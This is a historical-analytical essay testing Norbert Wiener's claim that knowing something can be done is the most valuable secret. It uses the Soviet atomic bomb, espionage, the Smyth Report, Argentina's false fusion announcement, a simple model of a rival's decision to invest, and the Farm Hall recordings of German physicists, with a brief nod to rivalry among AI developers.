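# Is knowing that something can be done the secret that matters most? The atomic bomb, DeepSeek and secrecy about frontier AI

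## What the claim says and why it might be true

When a country or company is the first to make something new work, showing the result tells its rivals that it can be done. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued that this was the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb, and that the United States gave it away by bombing Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. People now make the same argument about artificial intelligence, where developers have matched several of their competitors' new capabilities within months of seeing them. They often compare this to the four-minute mile, which other runners broke soon after the first one had. If the argument is right, a government or company that publishes its results but keeps its methods secret has already given away the more valuable information.

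A *demonstration* is a public event or credible announcement showing that someone has achieved a capability. A *follower* is a state, company or group that tries to achieve a capability another already has. The *lag* is the time between the first achievement and the follower's comparable one. Wiener's claim is about how a demonstration affects the lag.

### Wiener's argument and its forerunners

Wiener (1954), in the chapter *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy* of the second edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, applied an idea from codebreaking to the atomic bomb. He wrote that the most important thing a codebreaker can know about a message is that it is not gibberish. Senders exploit this by mixing meaningless strings of characters into their real traffic, so that the other side cannot tell a hard message from an empty one. Wiener thought of science as codebreaking too, with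 the laws of nature as the cipher, so he considered the existence of atomic explosives the largest single item of information that anyone could publish about them. Once a scientist knows that his problem has an answer, his whole attitude changes, and he is already "some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer".

Wiener also argued that talent and laboratories are so widely spread that once scientists know a problem has an answer, others can reach it more or less independently in "merely a few years anywhere in the world". Guards and safes do not help much, because a rival who cannot steal the documents can still run the experiments. So the one secret the United States might have kept was that a bomb was possible.

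The fifty per cent is rhetoric. Wiener measured nothing and did not say whether he meant half the years, the money or the difficulty. He also wrote after the Soviet test of August 1949, so he was explaining an outcome he already knew. The chapter is a polemic against the secrecy of the McCarthy years, and one of its examples slightly weakens his argument. During the war, an integral equation of a kind that Wiener had helped to solve came up in three separate military projects. Because secrecy kept the projects apart, getting the result to all of them took the equivalent of three independent discoveries, and the delay was between six months and a year, probably more. Wiener told the story to show how secrecy harms the side that practises it, but it shows equally well that lacking a method can delay capable people by a year.

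The idea was older than his book. In October 1945 the Atomic Scientists of Chicago, a group from the bomb project, declared in a statement printed in Time's *Heads Up* that the greatest secret about the bomb had been that it was possible. In the next sentence they said that the Smyth Report, the War Department's official account of the project, had "revealed the most essential secret" by describing the route that development had to take. So they named two different things as the most important secret, the possibility of a bomb and the general route to one. They expected other countries to need two to five years to build a bomb.

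In *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), which first circulated as a restricted Yale draft in February 1946, the book's editor, the strategist Bernard Brodie, made the military version of the argument. He wrote that the armed services had always taken it as an axiom that the only way really to keep a device secret is to keep its existence secret. He concluded that the essential basis of secrecy about the bomb had disappeared on 6 August 1945, when it was dropped on Hiroshima.

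Brodie was answering General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project and who told a public meeting in December 1945 that the bomb was a problem for his audience's grandchildren. The project's scientists disagreed almost unanimously. Groves replied that they did not understand the problem, which was one of engineering, and that the Soviet Union had nothing like America's engineers and industrial laboratories. Brodie took this seriously enough to set out the two hurdles that people thought critical, the engineering of the material and the design of the weapon, both of which were matters of method. But he rejected Groves's conclusion. The United States had needed two and a half years from the end of 1942, without being certain that it would succeed. Brodie thought it smug to suppose that another great nation would need twenty or thirty years when it knew that the Americans had done it. He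 also cited a naval officer from Los Alamos, who had told an audience that the team got past one especially difficult problem only because one scientist misunderstood another. Brodie said that American security could hardly depend on foreign scientists never having a similar accident.

Several physicists put the lag at about five years. Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe discussed it in "How close is the danger?", a chapter of *One World or None* (1946), the collection by Compton, Bohr and colleagues. According to Time's *World War III Preview*, which summarised the book, they believed that almost any industrial nation could start producing bombs in about five years without stolen secrets, because there was no essential secret. James Chadwick, the chief British adviser on the bomb, gave the same figure for any nation that had the raw materials, according to Time's *Atomic Age*. Brodie allowed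 five to ten years. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of 1946, an American plan for international control of atomic energy, acknowledged that informed people disagreed and spoke of a profound change within five to twenty years.

The Soviet Union took four years from Hiroshima to its first test. That is within the Chicago scientists' range and a year less than Seitz and Bethe expected. The people who thought the obstacle was mostly physics estimated the time much more accurately than Groves, who thought it was mostly engineering. But a good estimate of the lag does not establish why it was short.

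### Four kinds of knowledge

Wiener, Groves and the Chicago scientists partly meant different things by "secret". Baking bread illustrates the distinctions. Suppose a baker who has only ever used packet yeast eats a well-risen loaf at a neighbour's house and hears that it was made without packet yeast. She now has *feasibility knowledge*, because she knows only that such a loaf is possible. If the neighbour adds that he raised it with flour and water left to ferment for some days, she has *direction knowledge*, meaning she knows roughly what approach worked but not the details. The written recipe, with its weights, temperatures and times, is *method knowledge*; for a weapon or an AI system, the equivalents are designs, code and settings. If she follows the recipe exactly and her loaf still comes out dense, she lacks *tacit knowledge*, the feel for when dough is ready, which the neighbour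 has from years of practice and could not fully write down.

Wiener's argument is about feasibility, while the Chicago scientists did not separate feasibility from direction. Groves based his case on method and the industrial skill behind it, and Wiener had little patience with that sort of case. He mocked the American belief in a national gift called "know-how" and pointed out that the bomb had needed a Dane, an Italian and a Hungarian (Niels Bohr, Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard). But he then granted that the United States had the world's most developed technique for combining large numbers of scientists and large sums of money in one project. He also admired how French and English scientists could do great work with apparatus that an American high-school teacher would scorn, a skill he thought very few young Americans had. Skills like these are tacit knowledge, which a foreign government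 does not acquire by learning that a bomb has exploded.

A demonstration rarely reveals only that something is feasible. In his later article *Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons*, Brodie repeated that Hiroshima had given away the most important single secret about the bomb, its existence. He added that the attack also disclosed data on the bomb's destructive power and even some of its physical characteristics, because the Americans could not seal off a foreign city from foreign observers. It also encouraged a general loosening of security, and the Smyth Report was one result. Silence can also reveal the direction of the work. Brodie had written in 1946 that a government may stop its scientists from talking but cannot make them lie as a group, and that an informed listener can learn as much from the gaps in what they say as from the rest.

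Knowing which method to use can save a great deal of money. The American project pursued five production processes at once in case one or more failed, and all five worked. A country that had the Smyth Report could pick one and ignore the others, whereas the bombing of Hiroshima alone would not have shown it which four to skip. Brodie and colleagues printed an estimate that a country with the report could reach production comparable to America's for less than half the two billion dollars the United States had spent.

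### Three claims in one

The claim that knowing something can be done is the secret that matters most combines three separate claims. The first is that a demonstration makes rivals start, the second is that it shortens the search for those already looking, and the third and strongest is that it matters more to them than any secret of method. Each needs its own evidence, because a case can easily support the first two while contradicting the third.

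Brodie listed influencing an enemy's decision to start and hindering his search as separate purposes of secrecy about complex weapons. A government may want to avoid "stimulating the prospective enemy to emulation". It may also want to avoid making the enemy's task easier if he learns of the weapon anyway and tries to copy it.

The same article gives a good example of a rival that waited for a demonstration before it started. Around 1900 Grand Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German navy office, refused to adopt the submarine, partly because he thought richer states such as Britain and France should be the ones to waste money on experimental boats. Six other navies acquired about two hundred submarines between them while Germany had none. Then the Krupp firm built the Karp class for Russia and proved that submarines could be useful in combat, and in 1905 Tirpitz approved the purchase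 of one. The first German boat was as good as any of its day. Waiting did Germany little harm because arms makers of the period sold to anyone and governments seldom stopped them, so Germany could buy the methods once it had seen that they worked. Under modern secrecy, a government that waits for a demonstration learns that something can be done but not how to do it.

Why a demonstration should shorten a search is less obvious, since it does not make any experiment run faster. The most likely reason is that it changes what people conclude from failure. A team that is unsure whether its goal is attainable takes a failed experiment partly as a sign that it is not, while a team that has seen someone else succeed takes the same failure as a sign that it should try another approach. Funders reason in the same way, and they are slower to cut a programme to a token effort when they know that the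 goal can be reached.

### The rival's decision

A little arithmetic shows when a demonstration matters and when it does not. A rival believes with probability p that a thing is feasible. If it is, work on it succeeds at a rate of r per year, which makes the average wait 1/r years. Success is worth V, and the work costs c a year. In the near term, then, a year of work brings an expected p × r × V and costs c, and the rival works on the problem only while

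p × r × V > c, which is the same as p > c / (r × V).

The rule is not short-sighted, because the rival's belief can only fall until success comes. A project that is not worth pursuing this month will therefore not be worth pursuing next month either. After t years of work without success, the odds that the thing is feasible, p/(1 − p), have been multiplied by e^(−rt).

Take r = 0.2, V = 100 and c = 8. The threshold is 8 / (0.2 × 100) = 0.4. A rival that starts at p = 0.3 never begins work. One that starts at p = 0.5 begins, but gives up if it hasn't succeeded after ln(1.5)/0.2 ≈ 2 years, when its odds have fallen from 1 to 2/3 (p = 0.4). If the project is feasible, this rival has only a one-in-three chance of finding that out before it quits.

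If a demonstration sets p to 1, both rivals work until they succeed, and each has an expected five years to go. If knowledge of the method then leaks and doubles r to 0.4, the expected wait drops to two and a half years. Wiener's fifty per cent, taken literally as half of the time remaining, is the contribution of the method in this example. A rival that was already certain it could be done gains nothing from the demonstration, because it was already working and still has an expected five years to go.

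We can use the same numbers to compare the two kinds of secret directly. The table shows a rival's average net gain (the prize minus the costs, ignoring interest), assuming the project is feasible. "Method only" means that the rival learns a way to work twice as fast but not whether it will produce a result, as with the plans for a machine that nobody has yet seen run.

| Rival's belief beforehand | No help | Demonstration only | Method only | Both |
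|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.3 | 0 | 60 | 33 | 80 |
| p = 0.5 | 20 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| p = 1 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 80 |

For the doubter at 0.3, the demonstration is worth nearly twice as much as the method. The method still has some value because doubling r halves the threshold to 0.2, so even the doubter tries for about sixteen months. At 0.5 the two are worth the same. For the rival that was certain, the demonstration is worth nothing and the method 20. The crossing point of one half depends on the numbers chosen here, but with other numbers the bold form of Wiener's claim would still be true of rivals that doubted and not of those already convinced. We therefore can't say which secret mattered more without knowing what the other side believed beforehand. For the bomb that question is open, since Brodie himself noted that the Soviet government had learned of it before Hiroshima, through its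 own channels and then from the Americans at Potsdam.

Economists have studied decisions of this kind as research under uncertainty. *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi 1991) models competing firms that do not know the true rate at which their research will succeed. When one firm completes an intermediate stage, its rival's chance of winning falls because the rival is now behind. But the rival also learns that the project may not be so hard ("If you can do that, why not me?"), and the expected time to the discovery may shorten. Earlier models left out this encouragement. Choi suggests that it could also help explain why firms shelve innovations, presumably because a firm that shows an early success encourages its competitors.

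In *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (1997), Malueg and Tsutsui modelled how firms that go on without success grow pessimistic, spend less and may leave the race. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (2005), by Godfrey Keller, Sven Rady and Martin Cripps, analyses parties who can watch each other's attempts, so that all learn from one success that the thing works. Each then has a reason to let the others pay for the experiments, as Tirpitz did.

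A demonstration can change V as well as p. If a rival's new weapon frightens a government into valuing its own at 200 instead of 100, the threshold falls to 0.2, and a government at p = 0.3 starts work without revising its opinion of the physics. A demonstration can also lower V, which is the discouraging half of Choi's result. If the first to succeed takes most of the prize, through a patent or a captured market, and leaves less than 40 for anyone else, even a rival that is certain of success stays out.

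The other complication is that countries differ in capacity. A country with few engineers and little money might manage only r = 0.05. Even at p = 1, its expected return would be 5 a year against a cost of 8, so no demonstration would make the attempt worthwhile, though knowledge of the method or bought expertise might. Seitz and Bethe allow for this by writing "almost any industrial nation", whereas Wiener writes "anywhere in the world".

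### Argentina's fusion announcement

A demonstration influences rivals by changing what they believe, so a false one should also work, at least for a while. On 24 March 1951 President Juan Perón of Argentina told a news conference that his country had achieved the controlled release of atomic energy from hydrogen. He was claiming controlled fusion, the process that powers the sun, before the United States had exploded a hydrogen bomb. *Proyecto Huemul*, an account by the international fusion project ITER, traces the claim to Ronald Richter, an Austrian-born scientist for whom Perón had built a secret laboratory on a lake island in the Andes. That February, Richter had reported a "net positive result" based on Geiger counter readings. Scientists abroad soon dismissed the claim, and Richter eventually went to jail for misleading the president.

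Lyman Spitzer, a 36-year-old astrophysicist attached to the American hydrogen bomb programme, heard the news from his father over the telephone. On a skiing trip in Aspen, he spent days thinking about how a magnetic field might confine such a hot gas. He described his ideas to the US Atomic Energy Commission on 11 May and named the proposed device the stellarator. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Origins of U.S. International Fusion Collaborations* credits this thinking with starting the American fusion programme. According to the chronology in *On the history of the research into controlled thermonuclear fusion* (Shafranov, Bondarenko and Goncharov, 2001), Princeton University had a research contract by 7 July. The Commission went on to fund experiments at Los Alamos and Livermore as well, even though, according to ORNL (the Oak Ridge National Laboratory), the Argentine results had quickly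 turned out to be spurious. Spitzer did not take his method from Richter, who had no working method. Richter had fed hydrogen into an electric arc, whereas Spitzer designed a figure-eight magnetic bottle, which was ready for experiments by the autumn of 1953.

The announcement had less effect elsewhere. ITER says neither superpower was even contemplating controlled fusion when Perón spoke, but the chronology by Shafranov and colleagues contradicts this. Two British physicists had patented a fusion reactor in 1946, and others in Britain were running experiments by 1949. Edward Teller had held seminars on the subject in the United States just after the war. In the Soviet Union, Andrei Sakharov and Igor Tamm had worked on the theory of a magnetic reactor in the autumn of 1950, and officials were drafting a government resolution by February 1951. The news from Argentina sped up the Soviet decision.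 In mid-April a Soviet minister stormed into the study of Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the atomic project, with a magazine that reported Richter's success. Discussions intensified, and on 5 May Stalin approved the programme.

It is also doubtful that many of these people believed Perón, but they did not need to. If the threshold is 0.4, a scientist or official at 0.35 needs only a small increase in confidence, and a report that is probably wrong can provide it. Fear may have mattered as much as hope. Shafranov and colleagues say the main stimulus in both countries was a determination not to fall behind in the most powerful weapons, which in the model is a rise in V. Either way, a change of mind was enough to start real research, even though the achievement was imaginary. But the search that followed was harder than it would have been if the achievement had been real, and fifty years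 later enormous teams of scientists in many countries were still trying to make controlled fusion work.

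## The Soviet atomic bomb, 1942 to 1951

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after Hiroshima. Soviet intelligence had been reporting on the British and American work since 1941, and by August 1945 it had also obtained much of the method. The Soviet government therefore learned much less about the physics from Hiroshima than almost anyone else did. This makes the speed of the Soviet success, in a country poorer than the United States and badly damaged by war, weaker evidence for Wiener than it looks.

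### Before the spies

Soviet physicists worked out for themselves that a chain reaction was possible. According to *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001), Yuli Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich were the first in the world to publish calculations for one, in 1939 and 1940. In July 1940 three members of the Academy of Sciences warned the government that Britain, the United States and Germany were working feverishly on nuclear energy. The same year, physicists in Kharkov tried to register a uranium explosive as an invention, though Khariton later concluded that their design had nothing to do with a real bomb. One of them, Maslov, told the defence commissar that recent papers, most of them published abroad, suggested that a chain reaction was possible (*About Necessity to Organize Activities in the Use of Atomic Energy*, 1941).

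Officials practically ignored the inventors, and most scientists expected no practical result for at least fifteen or twenty years. Their doubts were more about cost and timing than about the physics, because the country had almost no uranium and a bomb would need a large new industry. A government at war wants to know whether it can have a bomb soon enough and at a price it can pay, and it could not learn that from the published physics.

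### Secret reports and silent journals

In September 1941 a Soviet agent in London reported a British committee's conclusion that a bomb could be ready in two years. Shamberg identifies the agent as Donald Maclean of the Foreign Office. In *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017), the historian instead credits John Cairncross, secretary to the minister who supervised the British project, as one of the biggest early sources. Reed and Kramish write in *Trinity at Dubna* (1996) that in the summer of 1941 Soviet intelligence collected the MAUD report, the British technical study that judged a bomb feasible and advised the government to build one.

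These papers gave Moscow some direction knowledge, since they pointed to one particular form of uranium. They also gave it imperfect feasibility knowledge. Nobody had yet produced a chain reaction, so the papers could show only that British scientists were confident a bomb could be built. Even that was new to Moscow. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that the Soviets had previously assumed such a weapon was out of reach for the foreseeable future.

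Stalin did not believe the reports. According to Shamberg, he thought such a powerful bomb was impossible and suspected an attempt to divert scarce resources from the war. Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, also thought the reports were probably a ploy to lead the Soviet Union into an expensive dead end, according to History Today's *Radioactive Leak*. This is the codebreaker's problem that Wiener started from, because an enemy who wanted to waste Soviet money would have planted very similar papers. Further reports reduced Beria's doubts, and on 10 March 1942 his commissariat prepared a letter to Stalin over his signature, stating that the British high command considered the problem of using uranium for military purposes solved in principle.

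Georgy Flerov, a 29-year-old physicist who had helped discover that uranium nuclei can split spontaneously, reached a similar conclusion without any spies. He noticed that American, British and German journals had stopped printing papers on fission, and he could not find one new result after the autumn of 1941. He inferred that these countries were secretly developing nuclear weapons. He wrote to leading physicists, the Academy and government officials, who practically ignored him, and in 1942 he wrote to Stalin.

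Flerov was right, but his evidence was ambiguous. Soviet research on fission had stopped too, because the physicists had joined the army or, like Kurchatov, gone to protect ships from magnetic mines. Foreign physicists might also have left fission for other war work. Even if Flerov had read the silence correctly, it showed only that other governments thought the research worth hiding, not that a bomb could be built. The secrecy did help to attract Soviet spies. Leonid Kvasnikov, who ran the scientific department of Soviet intelligence, noticed the same gap in the journals and asked his stations in four countries to find the places where people were working on uranium.

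Sources disagree about the letter's effect. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during World War II* credits Flerov with changing Stalin's mind in April 1942. Shamberg dates the letter to the middle of the year and thinks it merely added to numerous intelligence reports. Shamberg's version is easier to believe, since Beria's letter had already given Stalin the same warning in more detail.

### The small wartime project

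On 28 September 1942 the State Committee of Defence ordered work on uranium to resume. Its order, *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942), gave the Academy until 1 April 1943 to report on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was feasible. So the Soviet government was still asking that question a year after the message from London. In February 1943 it set up a project with Kurchatov as scientific head. By the end of April 1944 his laboratory employed 74 people, 25 of them scientists. That September he wrote to Beria pleading for more support, according to the Wilson Center's digital archive page *Pervukhin, Mikhail*.

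Soviet intelligence on the bomb grew faster than the Soviet laboratory. Reed and Kramish report that early in 1943 agents delivered detailed information about plutonium, which soon became the preferred Soviet route to a bomb. This was valuable guidance on which route to pursue, at a time when the Americans were paying for several at once.

Most of the information about how to build the bomb came later. Haynes told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that 1941 to 1943 were barren years in America for the KGB, his term for the Soviet intelligence service that later took that name. After that it had more success. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and secret communist, arrived with the British delegation and went on to Los Alamos, where he worked on the theory of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a physicist who had graduated from Harvard at eighteen, volunteered his help in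 the autumn of 1944 while on leave from Los Alamos. Russell McNutt, an engineer, worked in New York for the firm that designed major plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The KGB wanted him to move to Oak Ridge, but he had a family and had invested in a summer resort, so he only visited the site.

Haynes also writes that in 1943, two years before Hiroshima, Boris Podolsky went to the Soviet embassy with a memorandum on one way of separating uranium. Podolsky was an eminent theoretical physicist in Cincinnati, and he hoped for a senior scientific post in the Soviet Union. The KGB did not take up his offer. According to Haynes, it thought Russia already had plenty of good theorists and needed people who were working out how to turn the theory into an actual bomb.

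### Hiroshima and the decree of 20 August 1945

Speakers at a reunion of Soviet project veterans in Dubna, near Moscow, in May 1996 believed that Stalin had not understood the bomb's political importance until it devastated Hiroshima, according to Reed and Kramish. The Federation of American Scientists quotes Stalin as telling Kurchatov and others that Hiroshima had shaken the whole world and destroyed the balance of power. He wanted a bomb as soon as possible.

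Two weeks after the attack, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) put all work on uranium under a Special Committee chaired by Beria. The committee got its own staff and budget, and nobody outside could interfere with the work or ask about it without special permission. Its tasks included finding uranium at home and exploiting deposits in Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and other countries. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov that small-scale work was not worth the time and that he should proceed "on a Russian scale". According to Reed and Kramish, some 63,000 people were soon mining uranium, and 45,000 workers, along with uncounted prisoners, built the first production reactor and the facilities around it.

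A leap from 74 employees to an industry of this size is the best evidence that the demonstration mattered. But it is hard to say which part of the leadership's calculation Hiroshima changed. In the earlier example, a rival works on a problem only while p × r × V is greater than c. Keep r = 0.2 and V = 100, and suppose that the spy reports had brought Stalin to p = 0.5. Suppose also that the war doubled the yearly cost of a full programme from 8 to 16, because the army needed the same people and factories. A year of work then brings an expected 10 against a cost of 16, and he holds back. Any one of three changes would be enough to make him go ahead:

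- Certainty that a bomb is possible raises p to 1, and the expected return to 20.
- Fear of an American monopoly doubles V to 200, which also raises the return to 20.
- Peace brings c back down to 8, which is less than the original return of 10.

All three happened between May and September 1945. Stalin's reported words are about the balance of power (V). In *The Russian Nuclear Declassification Project*, Goncharov, Komov and Stepanov stress the need to mobilise resources (c) that the country had until then devoted entirely to victory. Wiener's argument is about p, which the spies had been working on for four years.

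Some of the acceleration came before Hiroshima. Soviet engineers began designing a production reactor in the spring of 1945. The Moscow Times' *German Role in Developing Soviet Nuclear Program Revealed in Newly Released Documents* (2025) reports that Beria ordered German special equipment moved to a Soviet laboratory on 15 May, less than a week after Germany surrendered. Marshal Zhukov later recalled that Stalin ordered faster work as soon as he returned from Potsdam, where Truman had told him about a new weapon. The conference ended four days before the attack on Hiroshima, so it is difficult to separate their effects.

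Point 13 of the August decree told Beria to organise foreign intelligence work to get more complete technical and economic information about the uranium industry and atomic bombs. Stalin had just seen that a bomb could be built, but he still wanted to know how to build one, which is a difficulty for Wiener's claim.

### The Smyth Report

A few days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US Army released the Smyth Report. General Groves had authorised it partly to limit what the project's scientists could reveal. He wanted to protect the details (method knowledge) but was willing to release the general picture (direction knowledge), including which production methods had worked. He thought anyone could learn that much from the newspapers. Critics at the time replied that the general picture was more useful to a country setting out to build a bomb, since such a country would discover the details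 along the way.

Soviet publishers printed tens of thousands of copies of the Smyth Report in translation, and it became a textbook for the project's scientists, according to Reed and the American physicist Arnold Kramish. Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn wrote in *The Gulag Archipelago* that he had a copy for two nights in a labour camp and later lectured on it to his cellmates. When Kramish examined the Russian edition in 1948, he found a sentence about trouble with the production reactors that the Americans had cut from their own second edition. The translators had worked mainly from that second edition, so they had evidently compared it with the first and could see what the Americans had removed.

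The leading Soviet physicists already knew everything in the Smyth Report and a good deal more. It was probably much more useful to the rest of the staff, because a published book could go to every chemist and engineer on the project. Soviet intelligence showed its material to only one or two people, who seemed like geniuses to their subordinates because they always guessed right. The report makes it harder to estimate how much the spies helped, because the Soviet Union would have had it from August 1945 even without them.

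### Waiting for plutonium

In June 1946 the government ordered a new design bureau to build two bombs. Goncharov and colleagues explain that the project's leaders had decided to copy the American designs as closely as they could, and that the stolen material made a very short schedule possible. The first bomb, a copy of the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki, was due for testing by 1 January 1948 but was about twenty months late.

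The main reason seems to have been the supply of material. In 1945 the Soviet Union had about five tonnes of uranium and few known deposits. Soviet teams then found 45 tonnes in eastern Germany, and Reed and Kramish say this saved perhaps a year by letting Kurchatov start at once on his first experimental reactor. But the production reactor needed 150 tonnes, three times as much as the two stocks together. The government sent more than 250 teams across the country to look for ore. The experimental reactor first ran on 25 December 1946 and the production reactor on 10 June 1948.

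The process for extracting plutonium then worked so much worse than predicted that the chemists had to redevelop it from scratch, with university equipment and no shielding. Liya Sokhina, who had come straight from university, recovered plutonium dust from the rafters with a broom. By the end of March 1949 the plant had produced its first 8.7 grams of metal, and by the end of June it had made enough for a bomb. The Soviet Union tested it two months later.

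Espionage helped much less with this part of the work. Vladimir Barkovsky, who had handled technical intelligence in London during the war, said at Dubna that the Soviets had connections inside the American plants but found it almost impossible to steal the details of reprocessing, metallurgy and fabrication. Much of that knowledge was tacit, and Sokhina's colleagues severely damaged their health acquiring it themselves. She said American secrets and the Smyth Report had both helped, but Soviet scientists had to do the hard and dangerous work of producing the plutonium.

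The Americans took 31 months to get from their first chain reaction to their first test. The Soviet Union took 32, even though it had seen the bomb demonstrated, read the Smyth Report and stolen the design. The two intervals alone cannot show how much that knowledge helped. It may have been worth very little once the industrial work began, or a devastated country might have taken far longer without it.

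### How much time the spies saved

Estimates of the time that espionage saved the Soviet Union are commonly between one and two years. They are expert judgements about how long the bomb would have taken without espionage. FAS gives about two years for all the Western spies together, "according to some estimates", but does not explain how anyone reached that figure. A Russian article on the site Libmonster says that Fuchs's information saved a year at most, and attributes this estimate to "many competent scientists".

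The next Soviet test gives some support to the higher figure. On 24 September 1951 the Soviet Union exploded an improved bomb of its own design, which weighed two-thirds as much as the copy and had twice the yield. One might argue that the first bomb would have come about two years later if it had also had to wait for a Soviet design.

But this assumes that the design was what held up the test. The team needed both a design and enough plutonium before it could begin about two months of preparation. Espionage saved time only if it brought forward whichever of the two was ready last. The table shows how much time espionage saved under different assumptions.

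| Without espionage, the Soviet design would have been ready in | Plutonium would have been ready in | Date of test | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1949 | Mid-1949 | August 1949 | None |
| Mid-1950 | Mid-1949 | August 1950 | One year |
| Mid-1951 | Mid-1949 | August 1951 | Two years |
| Mid-1950 | Mid-1950 | August 1950 | One year |

In the last row, two one-year delays add only one year in total, because the two kinds of work happen at the same time. We therefore can't simply add up the time saved from different sources.

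We can't tell from the 1951 test which row is right. Reed and Kramish write that the designers began work on their own bomb once they had the copy. If so, it took them about two years, and a team that had started on its own design in mid-1946 might have finished before the plutonium arrived. But the designers would have worked more slowly in 1946, without the three years they had spent learning from the copy by 1949. Espionage also affected the plutonium column. It pointed Kurchatov to plutonium in 1943, and he also learned from it about the reactor trouble that the Americans later tried to delete from the Smyth Report. But he could have read about both in that report in 1945, which is a reason to prefer the lower estimates.

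German specialists also helped the Soviet project. The Moscow Times quotes Pavel Oleynikov, a group leader at a Russian nuclear centre, as writing that the Soviets did not need them to build the bomb but that they certainly accelerated the work.

### The American forecasts

Groves was badly wrong to expect the Soviet bomb to take generations, and many others in Washington were also wrong. American estimates varied widely, though, because the government had very little information, as Holloway notes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*. Colonel Raymond Franck writes in a foreword to Shamberg's study that early American policy assumed the Soviets were about a decade away. The Soviet government did not announce its test. The Americans detected it with a monitoring system they had only just set up, and Truman told the public three weeks later.

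Reed and Kramish write that the belief that a Soviet bomb was decades away rested on the Soviet shortage of uranium. Once Stalin paid for a proper search, geologists found 50 deposits with reserves of 84,000 tonnes. The long forecasts therefore failed largely because the Soviet Union had more uranium than forecasters assumed, and because few Americans imagined how much money Stalin would spend and how many lives he would sacrifice. Neither mistake has much to do with whether Groves overvalued secrets of method or whether feasibility was the most important secret.

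The scientists' short forecasts fit the outcome surprisingly well. Seitz and Bethe's forecast of five years assumed no stolen secrets, and if espionage saved one or two years, the Soviet Union would have needed five or six without it. This supports Wiener's view only modestly, because the scientists relied on published physics and ordinary industrial competence as well as on the demonstration, and they knew no more about Soviet uranium than Groves did.

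### The demonstration or the stolen design

The argument that the demonstration mattered is that intelligence reports alone had not persuaded Stalin to commit to a large project. He had received them for nearly four years and given Kurchatov only a small laboratory, but within two weeks of Hiroshima he gave the project first priority. On this view, without a public explosion the stolen designs would have gone to a project too small to use them. But the war ended at the same time, which could also explain the change. Fuchs and Hall were also both at Los Alamos and could have reported a successful test even if the United States had never used the bomb. Stalin might have distrusted that report too, though probably less than he had distrusted a forecast from London in 1941.

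The case that the stolen design mattered starts with the Soviet leaders' decisions to copy the American bomb and to order more spying immediately after the demonstration. The designers disliked relying on an American bomb, but according to Reed and Kramish the penalty for failure was execution, and a copy was the safest choice. But Goncharov and colleagues insist that the Soviet team still had to verify everything with a full cycle of experiments and calculations. Khariton and Smirnov (1993), in *The Khariton version*, reject the claim that spies rather than physicists produced the first bomb. Khariton was the bomb's chief designer and had an obvious interest in saying so, but Barkovsky, the intelligence officer, said much the same at Dubna. Reed and Kramish were not entirely persuaded, because most of the scientists who denied receiving foreign help could not have known where their superiors'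 ideas came from.

The two explanations are partly compatible. The stolen plans were worth copying because the Americans had already exploded a bomb of that design in New Mexico and over Nagasaki. Without those explosions, Kurchatov would have had drawings of an untested bomb from a source that Stalin suspected of lying. He would still have known that a bomb worked if he had never seen the drawings, but he would have had to design his own, which his colleagues managed by 1951 at the latest.

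The demonstration probably does more than the design to explain when the Soviet Union began spending seriously. The design may account for a year or two of the four years that followed, most of which went to finding uranium and producing plutonium. This doesn't show that knowing a bomb was possible mattered more than knowing how to build one, because the Soviet Union had both kinds of knowledge. A fairer test would be a group of capable physicists who heard the news of Hiroshima but had no stolen papers.

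## What interned German physicists worked out after Hiroshima

From July 1945 until early January 1946, Britain interned ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, where British intelligence secretly recorded their conversations. Almost all of them had taken part in the German uranium project, which had produced neither a bomb nor a working reactor. They heard about Hiroshima on the evening of 6 August. Eight days later Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading theorist, lectured the others on how a uranium bomb works. He now estimated that it needed about a hundredth of the material he had suggested on the night of the news. Historians still disagree about whether he worked this out that week or had known it for years.

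### Why this is close to an experiment

The internees were experts. Heisenberg was a founder of quantum mechanics, and Otto Hahn had discovered fission in 1938 with Fritz Strassmann. Walker writes in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024) that all of them were physicists except Hahn and the isotope specialist Paul Harteck. Unlike Kurchatov, none of them had seen a stolen design. They also spoke freely, because they did not suspect anyone was listening. When Kurt Diebner, who had run the project for the army, wondered whether there were microphones, Heisenberg laughed and said the British did not know the real Gestapo methods.

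There was no control group of physicists who hadn't heard the news, so we can only compare what these men had done before it with what they did after. Their earlier beliefs therefore matter. The physicist Klaus Gottstein, writing for the American Physical Society in 2016, says that by 1941 Heisenberg had concluded that a bomb was feasible in principle but would take many years. He thought building one in wartime was beyond Germany and probably beyond its enemies too. He already believed the physics allowed a bomb, so he learned from Hiroshima only that a country at war had managed to produce the material and finish one.

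### The evening of 6 August

The British officer in charge told Hahn about the bomb shortly before dinner, and Hahn told the others. In German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, the officer reports that they refused to believe the news and thought it was a bluff to make Japan surrender. Heisenberg asked whether the announcement had used the word "uranium". When he heard that it had not, he decided that the weapon had nothing to do with atoms and suggested that some American dilettante had fooled the authorities. Hahn told the others that if the Americans had a uranium bomb, they were all second-raters, though he later said he would bet on Heisenberg's suggestion of a bluff.

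Heisenberg's colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker also doubted that the weapon involved uranium. But over the same dinner he made a version of Wiener's argument, nine years before Wiener's chapter. If a bomb was easy to make and the Allies knew it, he said, they must also know that the Germans would soon find out how.

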